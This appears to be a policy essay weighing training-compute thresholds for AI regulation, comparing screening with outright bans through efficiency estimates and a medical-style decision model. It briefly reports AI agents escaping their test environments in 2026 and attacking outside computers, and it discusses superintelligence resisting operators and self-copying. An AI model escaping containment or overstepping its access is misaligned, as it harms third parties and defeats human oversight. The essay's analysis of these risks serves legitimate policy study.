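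How much harm a model causes depends on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler list how many people want to misuse AI, what means they have, and how well society can withstand attacks and handle emergencies. A model that could shut down a hospital is less of a threat once hospitals have fixed the flaws it exploits, even though its training compute and test scores haven't changed.

The tests also have limits. Lee explains that METR, like most groups that test models, uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Real work often involves other people, and its goals can change. A model might do well on the tests but fail at a real attack that takes weeks and goes wrong in unexpected ways. It might also do harm that nobody thought to test for. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in 2026, AI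 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations' computers. Those attacks depended on the agents' hacking skill and on the failure of the testing environments to contain them.

This link is the least measured of the three. Heim and Koessler think an estimate of risk would be a better basis for a threshold than compute, but they reject it for now because it is much harder to obtain.

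### How fast efficiency is rising

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. When it triples, developers need a third of the compute to train an equally capable model. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency rises about threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated a rise of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

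These figures compound. The table converts each into a two-year gain, and the last column gives the compute that would then be needed to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Estimate | Gain in one year | Gain in two years | Orders of magnitude in two years | 10^26 FLOP becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 9× | 1.0 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, central | 6× | 36× | 1.6 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
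| Epoch AI, range | 1× to 50× | 1× to 2,500× | 0 to 3.4 | 10^26 to 4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI researcher, low | 16× | 256× | 2.4 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| MIRI researcher, high | 60× | 3,600× | 3.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

At the lowest central estimate of progress, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today (the American threshold) would need slightly more than 10^25 FLOP (the European threshold) two years from now. At the highest, it would need slightly more than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft treaty begins to require approval.

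Researchers disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Ho and colleagues asked how much compute it takes to predict text equally well, which leaves out progress in post-training. Measuring the compute needed to reach the same score on a set of tests includes that progress, along with gains from training small models on the output of large ones, which raises the estimate. The estimate can also be too high if developers have prepared their models for those particular tests.

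The answer also depends on the size of the training run, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about threefold. If it instead tested the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP, and the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, it would report a gain of only 2.5-fold.

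Both calculations are correct. The first suits a regulator who wants to know how far the largest runs have moved. The second is closer to what would happen under a ban, because nobody could legally use more compute to get the most from a new method. If Davidson is right about scale, a ban on large runs would also slow efficiency growth somewhat, though he guesses the effect is small when companies measure their progress every few months.

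The table uses the same gain for every year, but there are signs that the gain is growing. METR investigated Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI systems doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's figure covers all progress in capability, including gains from more compute, so it does not convert directly into a rate for efficiency. If better methods account for much of the acceleration, estimates based on data up to 2025 are too low for 2026.

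### Frontier models below 10^26

According to *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a short item from the Chinese news agency 财联社, Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. If so, Anthropic produced some of the world's most capable models with less than a fifth of the compute that xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4 a year earlier.

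The claim deserves some caution because Anthropic has not published totals for the individual models, and nobody outside the company has checked it. It also seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. That estimate, which Epoch AI marks as speculative, may be too high, or Anthropic may have needed less compute for its newer models. It is unclear whether the claim counts post-training and synthetic data.

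Anthropic has an interest in claiming that compute is a poor guide to capability. It was discussing with OpenAI how to pace the development of frontier models, and Mowshowitz notes that it prefers limits based on capability tests, a preference the claim supports. The claim could also mean that California's law did not apply to most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. But the claim fits what happened with GPT-5, and a large company would take a considerable risk by making a false statement that regulators could later check.

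If the statement is true, it matters for incident reporting in California, because SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Even for those models, the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

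The public debate has been about the second gap. Jefferson Public Radio observes that the law sets a high bar for reportable incidents. In a September 2026 order, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to loss of control, with the recent hacking incidents in mind. The agencies' report proposed a wide range of powers. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) dates the report to 16 November, and Newsom presented it on 18 November. Random Lengths News links its proposals to dozens of incidents in which models escaped from testing environments.

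The recommendations would make more incidents reportable and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The outlet lists no change to the 10^26 FLOP definition. Without one, the expanded rules could still leave out a break-in by a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can't tell whether this has already happened, because Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the threshold.

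### Hooker's objection and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that compute thresholds were shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* summarises her case, the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time, so a threshold that captures dangerous models this year may not do so later. More compute also does not always bring more risk, and thresholds ignore how much more people can get out of a model after training by the way they use it.

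Heim and Koessler, replying in the same year, accept that Hooker raises relevant challenges but argue that she misjudges what thresholds are for. They see a threshold as only a first filter before closer examination, so flagging some harmless models does little damage. They also expect efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

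Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's factual claims. GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with a stable relationship between training compute and capability, as are frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, if Anthropic's statement is accurate. Heim and Koessler's expectation of gradual change looks reasonable if the yearly gain is threefold, but much less so if it is sixteenfold. *Beyond Training* calls the idea that training compute determines capability false at the frontier, but it too would keep thresholds as a first screen.

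The reply holds because a first screen only has to be better than choosing models at random and easy enough to apply early, and training compute still meets both conditions. This doesn't justify a rule that makes the final decision about a model on compute alone, and Heim and Koessler do not claim that it does. They would allow compute-based precautions only if the developer can drop them when they turn out to be unnecessary. Their reply also has a weakness. A more careful second stage can correct the filter's false alarms but not its misses, because nobody examines the models that the filter let through.

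### Scatter and drift

Training compute is an imprecise guide to dangerous capability for two reasons, which call for different remedies. First, two developers can use the same amount of compute in the same month, and one can get a much more dangerous model because it has better data or better post-training. Second, rising efficiency reduces the compute that every developer needs to reach a given capability.

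Suppose that training a model with a dangerous ability takes between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP this year, depending on the developer, and that the models are spread evenly over those two orders of magnitude. A threshold of 10^25 covers all of them, and one of 10^26 covers half. If efficiency rises threefold a year, the same ability will take between about 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP in two years. The 10^25 threshold will then cover about half of the dangerous models, and the 10^26 threshold about 2%. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the lower threshold will cover 22% and the higher one none. If it rises sixteenfold a year, neither will cover any.

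This example leaves out the growth in compute used for the largest training runs, which has been about fivefold a year since 2020. Frontier developers may keep using enough compute to stay above a fixed threshold. The models that fall below it would then come mostly from developers a year or two behind, with abilities that frontier companies had already reported. By then a regulator may know how dangerous those abilities are, but it can no longer use the threshold to identify who has them.

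A regulator can make up for drift by lowering the threshold as efficiency rises, provided it knows how fast efficiency is rising. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^23 within two years to cover the same share of dangerous models. That is below the 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP that Meta used for the smallest Llama 3 model in 2024. If the true rate were threefold, a threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 would have been low enough, and the regulator would be examining many models unnecessarily.

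Moving the threshold doesn't change how much capability varies among models trained with the same compute. A lower threshold covers more dangerous models from unusually efficient developers, but also more harmless models that used as much compute. To tell them apart, a regulator needs information about the particular model, such as its training data, post-training or test results.

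## The case for screening low and prohibiting high, and the precautionary reply

Training compute is weak evidence of danger, so some writers think regulators should ask questions early but wait for test results before doing anything drastic. Others conclude from the same weak evidence that governments should forbid large training runs now, because it may be too late by the time the results are in.

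### The proportionality argument

The argument for screening low and prohibiting high has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training compute is a crude guide to how dangerous a model is.
2. A crude measure should carry only consequences that are cheap and easy to reverse.
3. Scrutiny is cheap and easy to reverse, and a ban on training is neither.
4. Therefore a screening threshold may be low, but a prohibition threshold should be high, or there should be none.

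Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should carry "less costly and less definitive requirements", and that expensive and final decisions should rest on better evidence, such as test results. They also argue that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. A higher threshold covers fewer harmless models, which matters more when the requirement is a ban than when it is only paperwork.

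These two rules differ slightly on compute bans. The rule about crude measures seems to exclude a ban at any level, because raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP does not make compute a precise measure of danger, while the rule about strictness allows a ban that starts high enough. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take a view closer to the first rule. They count starting a large training run as a high-stakes decision for a company, and they argue that compute should not set the conditions for going ahead with a risky activity. They would use compute to select models for closer examination, and capability thresholds, meaning limits on what a tested model can do, to trigger responses such as a pause.

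Heim and Koessler generally oppose using compute to decide which safety measures a developer must ultimately take, but accept that there may be exceptions when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich firms. Their example is requiring large suppliers of computing power to check who their customers are, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

Other industries already use two levels with a band between them. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until any further step would cost far more than it is worth. The upper limit can work as a ban because it refers to the harm itself. Nobody can convert 10^26 FLOP into a yearly chance of death, so a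 compute ban would need a different justification.

Hardly anyone disputes that compute is a crude measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it problematic to assume that a threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones. Even MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which defends a ban at a low threshold, lists much the same weaknesses as Heim and Koessler. It adds that compute tracks capability more closely when governments also restrict research into better algorithms, as MIRI's draft treaty would. If governments could enforce that restriction, a fixed threshold would go out of date more slowly, though some developers would still get more out of the same compute than others.

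It is less clear that a crude measure should always have mild consequences. When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, people reasonably take drastic steps on poor evidence. Officials who find cracks of unknown depth in a dam may evacuate the valley below before measuring them. The comparison is imperfect, because the residents can go home in a week if the cracks are shallow, whereas a training ban might last for decades. But it shows that the size of the possible harm matters as well as the quality of the evidence.

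The usual statements of proportionality do not rule out a severe measure against a severe enough risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls for obligations commensurate with the associated risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls for oversight proportionate to the level of risk, so that governments do not needlessly slow low-risk training runs. Scher and colleagues, who would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP, also call their measures proportionate.

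### What scrutiny costs

Scrutiny is cheap for the developer of a very large model, but it may not be for developers of the smaller models that a low threshold mostly covers. The table compares Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million in chip costs for a run of 10^25 FLOP with two hypothetical charges, $500 in staff time for a filing and $1 million for an evaluation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip cost of the run | $500 filing as a share of chip cost | $1 million evaluation as a multiple of chip cost |
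|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | $7,000 | 7% | 143 |
| 10^23 | $70,000 | 0.7% | 14 |
| 10^24 | $700,000 | 0.07% | 1.4 |
| 10^25 | $7 million | 0.007% | 0.14 |
| 10^26 | $70 million | 0.0007% | 0.014 |

Even a university laboratory can afford the filing at every level. The evaluation costs more than the chips for any run up to 10^24 FLOP, and a small developer would probably give up the project. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this point against critics who would drop compute thresholds and test every new model instead. It predicts that such a requirement would put many startups out of business, and that testers would run thousands of evaluations on predictably harmless models.

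Screening takes up regulators' time too. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had done so by the time the article appeared. If two specialists needed a month to check the test results for one model, an office of ten would need more than three years to check 200, and many more models would arrive in the meantime. The office would have to skim most of the reports and might overlook a dangerous model that its developer had reported.

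So the argument supports a low threshold for notification, but not for every form of scrutiny. A duty to evaluate needs a higher threshold than a duty to notify, for the same reason that a ban needs a higher one still. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in the United States in 2024, graded its requirements in this way. According to the same article, developers of lower-compute models would have had to register and run standard tests, while developers of higher-compute models would have had to submit a safety plan and get a permit before training.

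Prior approval is also a form of scrutiny, and leaving chips idle during a long wait for it can cost more than the training run. If the case for screening low depends on scrutiny costing little, it does not justify a low licensing threshold when the regulator is slow.

### Whether a ban can be undone

A training ban is easier to undo than a catastrophe, in that a government can lift the ban and developers can then train the models they had planned. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered virus, and human extinction would leave no one to correct the mistake that led to it.

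However, lifting a ban doesn't recover the time lost under it. If a model would have helped chemists find a drug five years sooner, the deaths of patients who needed it in those five years are also irreversible. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose might last for decades, and they acknowledge that states could misuse some of its measures, such as tracking researchers, for authoritarian ends. A government that acquired those powers might be reluctant to give them up when the ban ended.

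A ban also makes it harder to find out whether it is necessary. Heim and Koessler expect screening thresholds to rise over time as regulators learn which models are harmless, and they recommend reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months. Regulators can learn this from the models that developers report and test. A prohibition threshold stops anyone from training new models above it, and therefore from testing them, so a ban on harmless runs could stay in place because nobody can produce evidence against it.

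MIRI's proposal reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People could keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so researchers could still study large models and test safety methods on them. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has solved its problems for years in a row and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers could build some of that record on existing models, but the ban would prevent them from testing whether the methods work on much more capable ones.

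Relying on scrutiny can also have irreversible results. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can copy them and train the model further. A regulator that discovers a danger a month later can fine the developer but can't recall the copies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that such open models may deserve a lower threshold for at least some requirements.

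### The assumption that someone will catch the danger later

The proportionality argument also depends on the premise that if a model is dangerous, someone will discover this after training and prevent the harm. Its defenders don't always state this premise. If it is false, treating a dangerous model mildly at the compute threshold only postpones the damage.

The premise can fail in several ways. A dangerous model may fall below the screening threshold, so nobody examines it. A low threshold makes this less likely, which is one of the best reasons for having one. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could also leave a margin of about an order of magnitude, because developers may later find post-training methods that make models of a given size more capable.

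Evaluators may also miss the danger if their tests are unreliable, or find it too late to act, for example after thieves have copied the parameters or the developer has used the model internally for weeks. The AI agents that broke out of their testing environments in 2026 showed that harm can begin during the tests meant to prevent it. Those incidents were serious but survivable, and companies and officials learned something from them about what the agents could do. They are evidence that containment sometimes fails, but not that it fails permanently.

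Heim and Koessler would allow removable precautions, such as strong security for a model's parameters from the start of training, and these partly answer this problem. They protect well against theft but help less against a model that causes harm through its own actions, since its developer has to run the model to test it.

### The precautionary argument

MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denies that people can rely on catching the danger later. Its main concern is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In the same form as before, the case that its Technical Governance Team makes in its account of the thresholds is:

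1. Nobody can know what a model is capable of until after training.
2. A dangerous enough model may be impossible to contain once it exists.
3. Nobody knows how much training compute would produce such a model.
4. A limit that is too high could lead to human extinction, which would be far worse than the loss of benefits under a limit that is too low.
5. Therefore the ban itself should start low, well below the largest runs that developers carry out today.

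MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but a developer could cross such a limit by accident and find out only by testing the finished model. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the driver should brake hard.

The claim that capability is unknown until after training is slightly too strong. Developers can test a partly trained model, and a regulator could require such tests at set points and stop the run if the results were alarming. But these tests may miss abilities that post-training later brings out, and the partly trained model may already be dangerous.

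Scher and colleagues give several reasons why containment might fail. If using a model could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would require much more intrusive inspection. If a model could automate AI research, it might find methods that need less hardware, which would make a limit on training compute ineffective. They also doubt that society could adapt in time. Attackers might use AI to break into critical computer systems before defenders had secured them all, and some weapons, possibly biological ones, may be too difficult to defend against.

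These reasons show that a dangerous model might be impossible to contain, but not how likely that is. Koessler and colleagues make a similar criticism of companies, which seem to set capability thresholds mostly by asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how probable the harm is. The limits can then be too strict, since people who want to misuse a model may not have access to it, or society may improve its defences. The same objection applies to a ban based on what a model might do. But Koessler and colleagues also explain that better estimates are hard to make, because there are few past incidents to learn from and estimates are least reliable for rare and enormous harms.

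There is stronger evidence that we don't know how much compute is dangerous, since a forecast of a model's prediction error does not show what the model will be able to do. MIRI admits that its own proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would be a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the treaty began.

But if nobody knows what level of compute is dangerous, a government cannot decide where to put the ban from that uncertainty alone. The same uncertainty is a reason to go lower from any starting point, including 10^24 FLOP. MIRI stops at 10^24 because it also wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, so it too is weighing benefits against danger. Other supporters of a ban weigh them very differently. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposals whose prohibition thresholds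 range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 law article, argues on legal grounds that states must act against a potentially existential threat even without scientific certainty, and that the benefits of AI do not justify a delay. Governments can correct some of their mistakes as they go with slower dangers such as climate change, but they may have only one chance to keep control of AI. This is a good case against doing nothing. But a government that requires notification, evaluation and strict security is also acting without certainty, so the duty to act favours a ban only if those milder steps would probably fail.

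### The benefits a ban would give up

Opponents of a ban with a low compute threshold object first to the losses it would cause. MIRI agrees that a threshold set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Scher and colleagues list losses for industry and financial markets, as well as the useful abilities that future models would have had. Revenue may understate the full loss. Koessler and colleagues note that shipping regulators have used revenue to measure an industry's benefit to society, but warn that AI revenue may not reflect gains such as fundamental scientific advances.

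The draft treaty would limit the loss by letting people keep using existing models and letting governments make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The main loss would be the extra value of new general-purpose models over existing ones. That may still be very large, particularly if the ban lasts for decades.

Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, should be enough to stop. They add that society strictly controls risks hundreds of times less likely, as in the nuclear industry. This is a powerful argument for stopping at some point, but the 10% refers to future advances in AI as a whole, not to any particular training run. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% and the danger is equally likely to appear anywhere in the next five orders of magnitude of training compute. The next tenfold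 increase would then carry a risk of about 2%. That is 200 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for a nuclear plant, even though that limit concerns the death of one person.

On these invented figures, the case for stopping the next tenfold increase is strong. The figures provide much less evidence about runs smaller than the ones developers have already completed, and a ban at 10^24 FLOP would apply to many of these smaller runs.

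### The safe record of larger runs

By outside estimates, developers have already trained dozens of models above 10^25 FLOP, up to Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times the limit in the draft treaty. None of these models has caused a catastrophe, and MIRI, which drafted the treaty, writes that the frontier models of the time "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense". A ban at 10^24 would therefore forbid training runs far smaller than ones MIRI considers to have been safe.

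Other writers base screening thresholds on the record of existing models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that the screening threshold should not be set below the frontier, since smaller general-purpose models have not posed extreme risks. Transformer proposes setting a threshold just above the compute used for the current generation, testing every model that exceeds it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

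The usual answer is that past runs reveal little about the next scale. When OpenAI was developing GPT-3, smaller versions got almost every problem wrong on an arithmetic test, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this case and the objection that such jumps can come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. But all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many dangers, such as an attack on a power station, which either shuts it down or doesn't. If the first uncontrollable model causes human extinction, the safety record will be perfect until then, so a perfect record offers little reassurance.

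The precautionary reply works well against anyone who cites the safety of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run to justify one of 10^28. It doesn't explain why a government should forbid runs of 10^25. A ban just above the largest run so far would also prevent runs at the next scale, while giving up far fewer of the benefits of training.

MIRI argues for the lower threshold on the grounds that rising algorithmic efficiency will gradually make the safety record of today's large runs irrelevant to new runs of 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size would match Grok 4's abilities once efficiency had risen 500-fold since Grok 4's release in July 2025. Based on the previous section's estimates, that would take roughly 5.7 years at a threefold gain per year, 3.5 years at sixfold, 2.2 years at sixteenfold and 1.5 years at sixtyfold.

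At the slower rates of efficiency growth, the record would support allowing runs of 10^24 FLOP until about 2029 or 2031, but at the fastest rate it would do so only until around the beginning of 2027. MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to take effect, so its threshold looks prudent if efficiency rises sixteenfold a year or more, and very cautious if it rises threefold. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. If those restrictions worked, efficiency would rise more slowly, the record would stay relevant for longer, and governments would have less reason to keep the ban's threshold so low.

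MIRI also argues for a wide margin because the frontier may already be close to some of the dangers. When MIRI wrote, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models gave substantial help to beginners trying to make biological or chemical weapons, and there were signs that AI was speeding up AI research inside the companies. The record looks less reassuring since the attacks by escaped agents in 2026, although all of them fell far short of a catastrophe.

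### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the academic dispute about compute thresholds is over how well compute measures risk. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature. Some researchers defend the thresholds if governments apply them well, others would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would combine them with measures closer to risk. Even if researchers agreed on this, they could still disagree about whether to ban large runs. Heim and Koessler, like MIRI, consider compute imprecise but would use it to decide which runs deserve scrutiny. MIRI would begin monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European screening threshold.

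Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator who cannot tell which large models are dangerous should not restrict them all, while MIRI treats the same uncertainty as a reason to stay well below any level that might be dangerous. Heim and Koessler's conclusion is sound if someone can still prevent the harm after training. If nobody can, the decision whether to allow the run is the last chance to prevent it, and the regulator has to use whatever evidence exists beforehand, even if it is crude.

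The answer may depend on the kind of danger. A model that could help a terrorist make a virus does no harm while it sits on a secure computer, because someone has to use it to cause harm. The developer can test it and decide not to release it. The proportionality argument looks convincing here, as long as the tests and security are good. A superintelligent system that resisted its operators might do harm as soon as someone ran it. Scher and colleagues accept a version of this distinction. They think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that people might cause with AI as a tool, and they propose a halt mainly because of systems that could permanently disempower humanity.

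Some evidence could narrow this disagreement. If evaluators repeatedly found dangerous abilities before release, and developers kept those models secure for years, it would be harder to argue for a ban far below the frontier. If an AI system copied itself onto outside computers and nobody managed to remove every copy, that would weaken the claim that a regulator can safely wait for test results. Neither would show directly what a superintelligence could do, so people who think it would differ in kind from today's models might reasonably remain unconvinced.

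The two sides also weigh mistakes differently, and more evidence might not resolve that. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. These limits differed by a factor of 100,000 even though they covered familiar dangers, such as the transport of hazardous chemicals. Two governments could agree on how likely a training run is to end in disaster, and on what the model would be worth if it didn't, and still disagree about whether to allow the run.

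## How a second threshold changes the cost of mistakes

A regulator can allow, scrutinise or forbid a planned training run. Doctors face much the same choice when, as often happens, they have to act before they know whether a patient is ill. They can send the patient home, order a test or start treatment at once, and each choice is wrong for some patients. Since 1980, doctors have had a method for making this choice, which they can also use to work out when a test is not worth ordering.

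### Leave alone, test or treat

A doctor without a test must decide whether to treat a patient who may be sick. Treating a healthy patient does some harm, and so does leaving a sick one untreated. The doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the point where the two expected harms (the size of each harm multiplied by its chance) are equal. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two cases. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be almost certain a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before they use it.

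A test splits this one cut-off into two. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, called the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should order the test and follow its result. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

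A doctor may skip the test for someone who is probably ill because the result would not change the treatment. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* compares two patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis. For one, a negative result makes the disease unlikely enough to withhold treatment. The other is so likely to have it that treatment remains the better choice even after a negative result, so the test is pointless. Testing is also pointless when the disease is so unlikely that even a positive result would not justify treatment.

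The two cut-offs can be far apart. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports cut-offs that researchers inferred from doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. For an unstable hospital patient with possible tuberculosis of the lungs, the single cut-off for treatment was a 3.4% probability of disease. With a rapid test available, the doctor should test from 0.08% and treat without testing from 23%. For a stable patient, who can safely wait, the single cut-off was 79.6%, and the two cut-offs with a test were 8.2% and 97%.

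### The same choice in law

Courts and agencies also decide in stages. In *Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2013) asks when a tribunal should drop a case early and when it should spend money to learn more. Most of the article concerns past conduct, where the prospect of a lawsuit deters harmless acts as well as harmful ones. When an authority decides what people may do in future, as with licences, mergers and new drugs, Kaplow finds the problem simpler and similar to the medical one.

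Further inquiry is useful only if it might change the authority's decision. If the authority would otherwise allow an activity, inquiry is worthwhile when the expected gain from stopping harmful activities exceeds the expected loss from mistakenly stopping harmless ones plus the cost of the inquiry. If the authority would otherwise forbid the activity, the gain comes from allowing harmless activities and the loss comes from mistakenly allowing harmful ones.

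According to Kaplow, the authority should also decide immediately if the evidence is already strong and more would be expensive, as a doctor does when treatment is almost certainly right. When an inquiry costs so much and reveals so little that it is never worth making, the authority should choose between yes and no without one.

### The expected loss from each choice

Neither Pauker and Kassirer nor Kaplow wrote about AI. This section applies their reasoning to training runs as an illustration. Every number in the table is also illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities.

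| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the run is dangerous | varies |
| M | cost of a miss | 1,000 |
| B | cost of blocking a harmless run | 10 |
| s | cost of scrutinising one run | 0.1 |
| d | sensitivity of scrutiny | 0.8 |
| f | false-alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that the regulator blocks after scrutiny | 0.1 |

If one unit is a million dollars, a miss costs $1 billion, the amount of damage in California's definition of a catastrophe. Blocking a harmless run costs $10 million, and scrutinising one costs $100,000.

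The expected losses are:

allow: pM

forbid: (1 − p)B

scrutinise: s + p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fB

Allowing a run has a cost only if the run is dangerous, and forbidding it has a cost only if it would have been harmless. Scrutinizing a run always costs s, and the regulator still misses a share 1 − d of the dangerous runs it scrutinizes and blocks a share f of the harmless ones.

"Dangerous" here has to mean that the run would cause the harm M if the regulator allowed it without scrutiny. If it meant only that someone could use the model to cause harm, M would have to be smaller to reflect the chance that nobody does. A regulator who included that chance in both p and M would count it twice. *The threshold model revisited* raises this problem in medicine, where doctors often define a disease by the outcomes that treatment is supposed to prevent.

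A regulator that cannot scrutinise has one line to find, the chance of danger at which allowing and forbidding cost the same. Setting pM equal to (1 − p)B gives

single line: p = B / (M + B)

With scrutiny available, the lower line is where allowing a run costs as much as scrutinising it:

pM = s + p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fB

Subtracting p(1 − d)M from both sides leaves pdM = s + (1 − p)fB. This is Kaplow's test for an authority that would otherwise say yes, with the gain from stopping dangerous runs on the left and the two costs on the right. Solving for p gives

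lower line: p = (s + fB) / (dM + fB)

At the upper line, forbidding costs as much as scrutinising:

(1 − p)B = s + p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fB

Subtracting (1 − p)fB leaves (1 − p)(1 − f)B = s + p(1 − d)M, which is Kaplow's test for an authority that would otherwise say no. The solution is

upper line: p = ((1 − f)B − s) / ((1 − d)M + (1 − f)B)

De Rooij and colleagues use the same formulas but leave out s. According to the review, a test that is itself expensive or harmful may not be worth using on a patient only slightly above the lower cut-off.

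### What scrutiny saves

With the illustrative values, the single line is 10/1,010, or 0.99%. The lower line is 1.1/801, or 0.14%, and the upper line is 8.9/209, or 4.3%. A regulator that can only allow or forbid a run should forbid it if more than about one in 100 similar runs is dangerous. If the regulator can also scrutinize runs, it should start doing so at about one in 730 and forbid runs only from about one in 23.

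The table gives the expected loss per run at four levels of danger.

| Chance of danger | Allow | Scrutinise | Forbid | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 10.0 | allow |
| 1% | 10.0 | 3.1 | 9.9 | scrutinise |
| 4% | 40.0 | 9.1 | 9.6 | scrutinise |
| 10% | 100.0 | 21.0 | 9.0 | forbid |

Scrutiny helps most near the single line, where allowing a run and forbidding it have almost the same expected cost. If 1,000 planned runs each have a 1% chance of being dangerous, and ten of them are, allowing them all costs 10,000 because all ten do their harm. Forbidding them all costs 9,900 because the regulator blocks 990 harmless runs. Scrutinising them all costs 100 in fees, 2,000 for the two dangerous runs it misses and 990 for the 99 harmless runs it blocks, a total of 3,090, which is less than a third of the cost of either alternative.

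Adding a scrutiny threshold moves the ban threshold up. Runs with a chance of danger between 0.99% and 4.3%, which a single threshold would ban, would face only scrutiny. Scrutiny also reaches runs between 0.14% and 0.99%, which the regulator would otherwise ignore. A government that adds a scrutiny threshold but leaves its ban where it was gets only part of the benefit, because it still bans runs that it could scrutinize at lower cost.

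A larger M shifts all the lines down together. If a miss cost a million units instead of a thousand, the lower line would be 0.00014% and the upper one 0.0045%. Both would be roughly a thousand times lower than before, and the upper line would still be about 32 times the lower. People who disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be should therefore agree on having a middle band but disagree about where it lies.

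### When there is no middle band

The easiest place to check whether scrutiny is worth having is the single line. There, allowing and forbidding each cost MB/(M + B), or 9.9 in the example. Putting the same value of p into the formula for scrutiny shows that a middle band exists only if

s < (d − f) × MB / (M + B)

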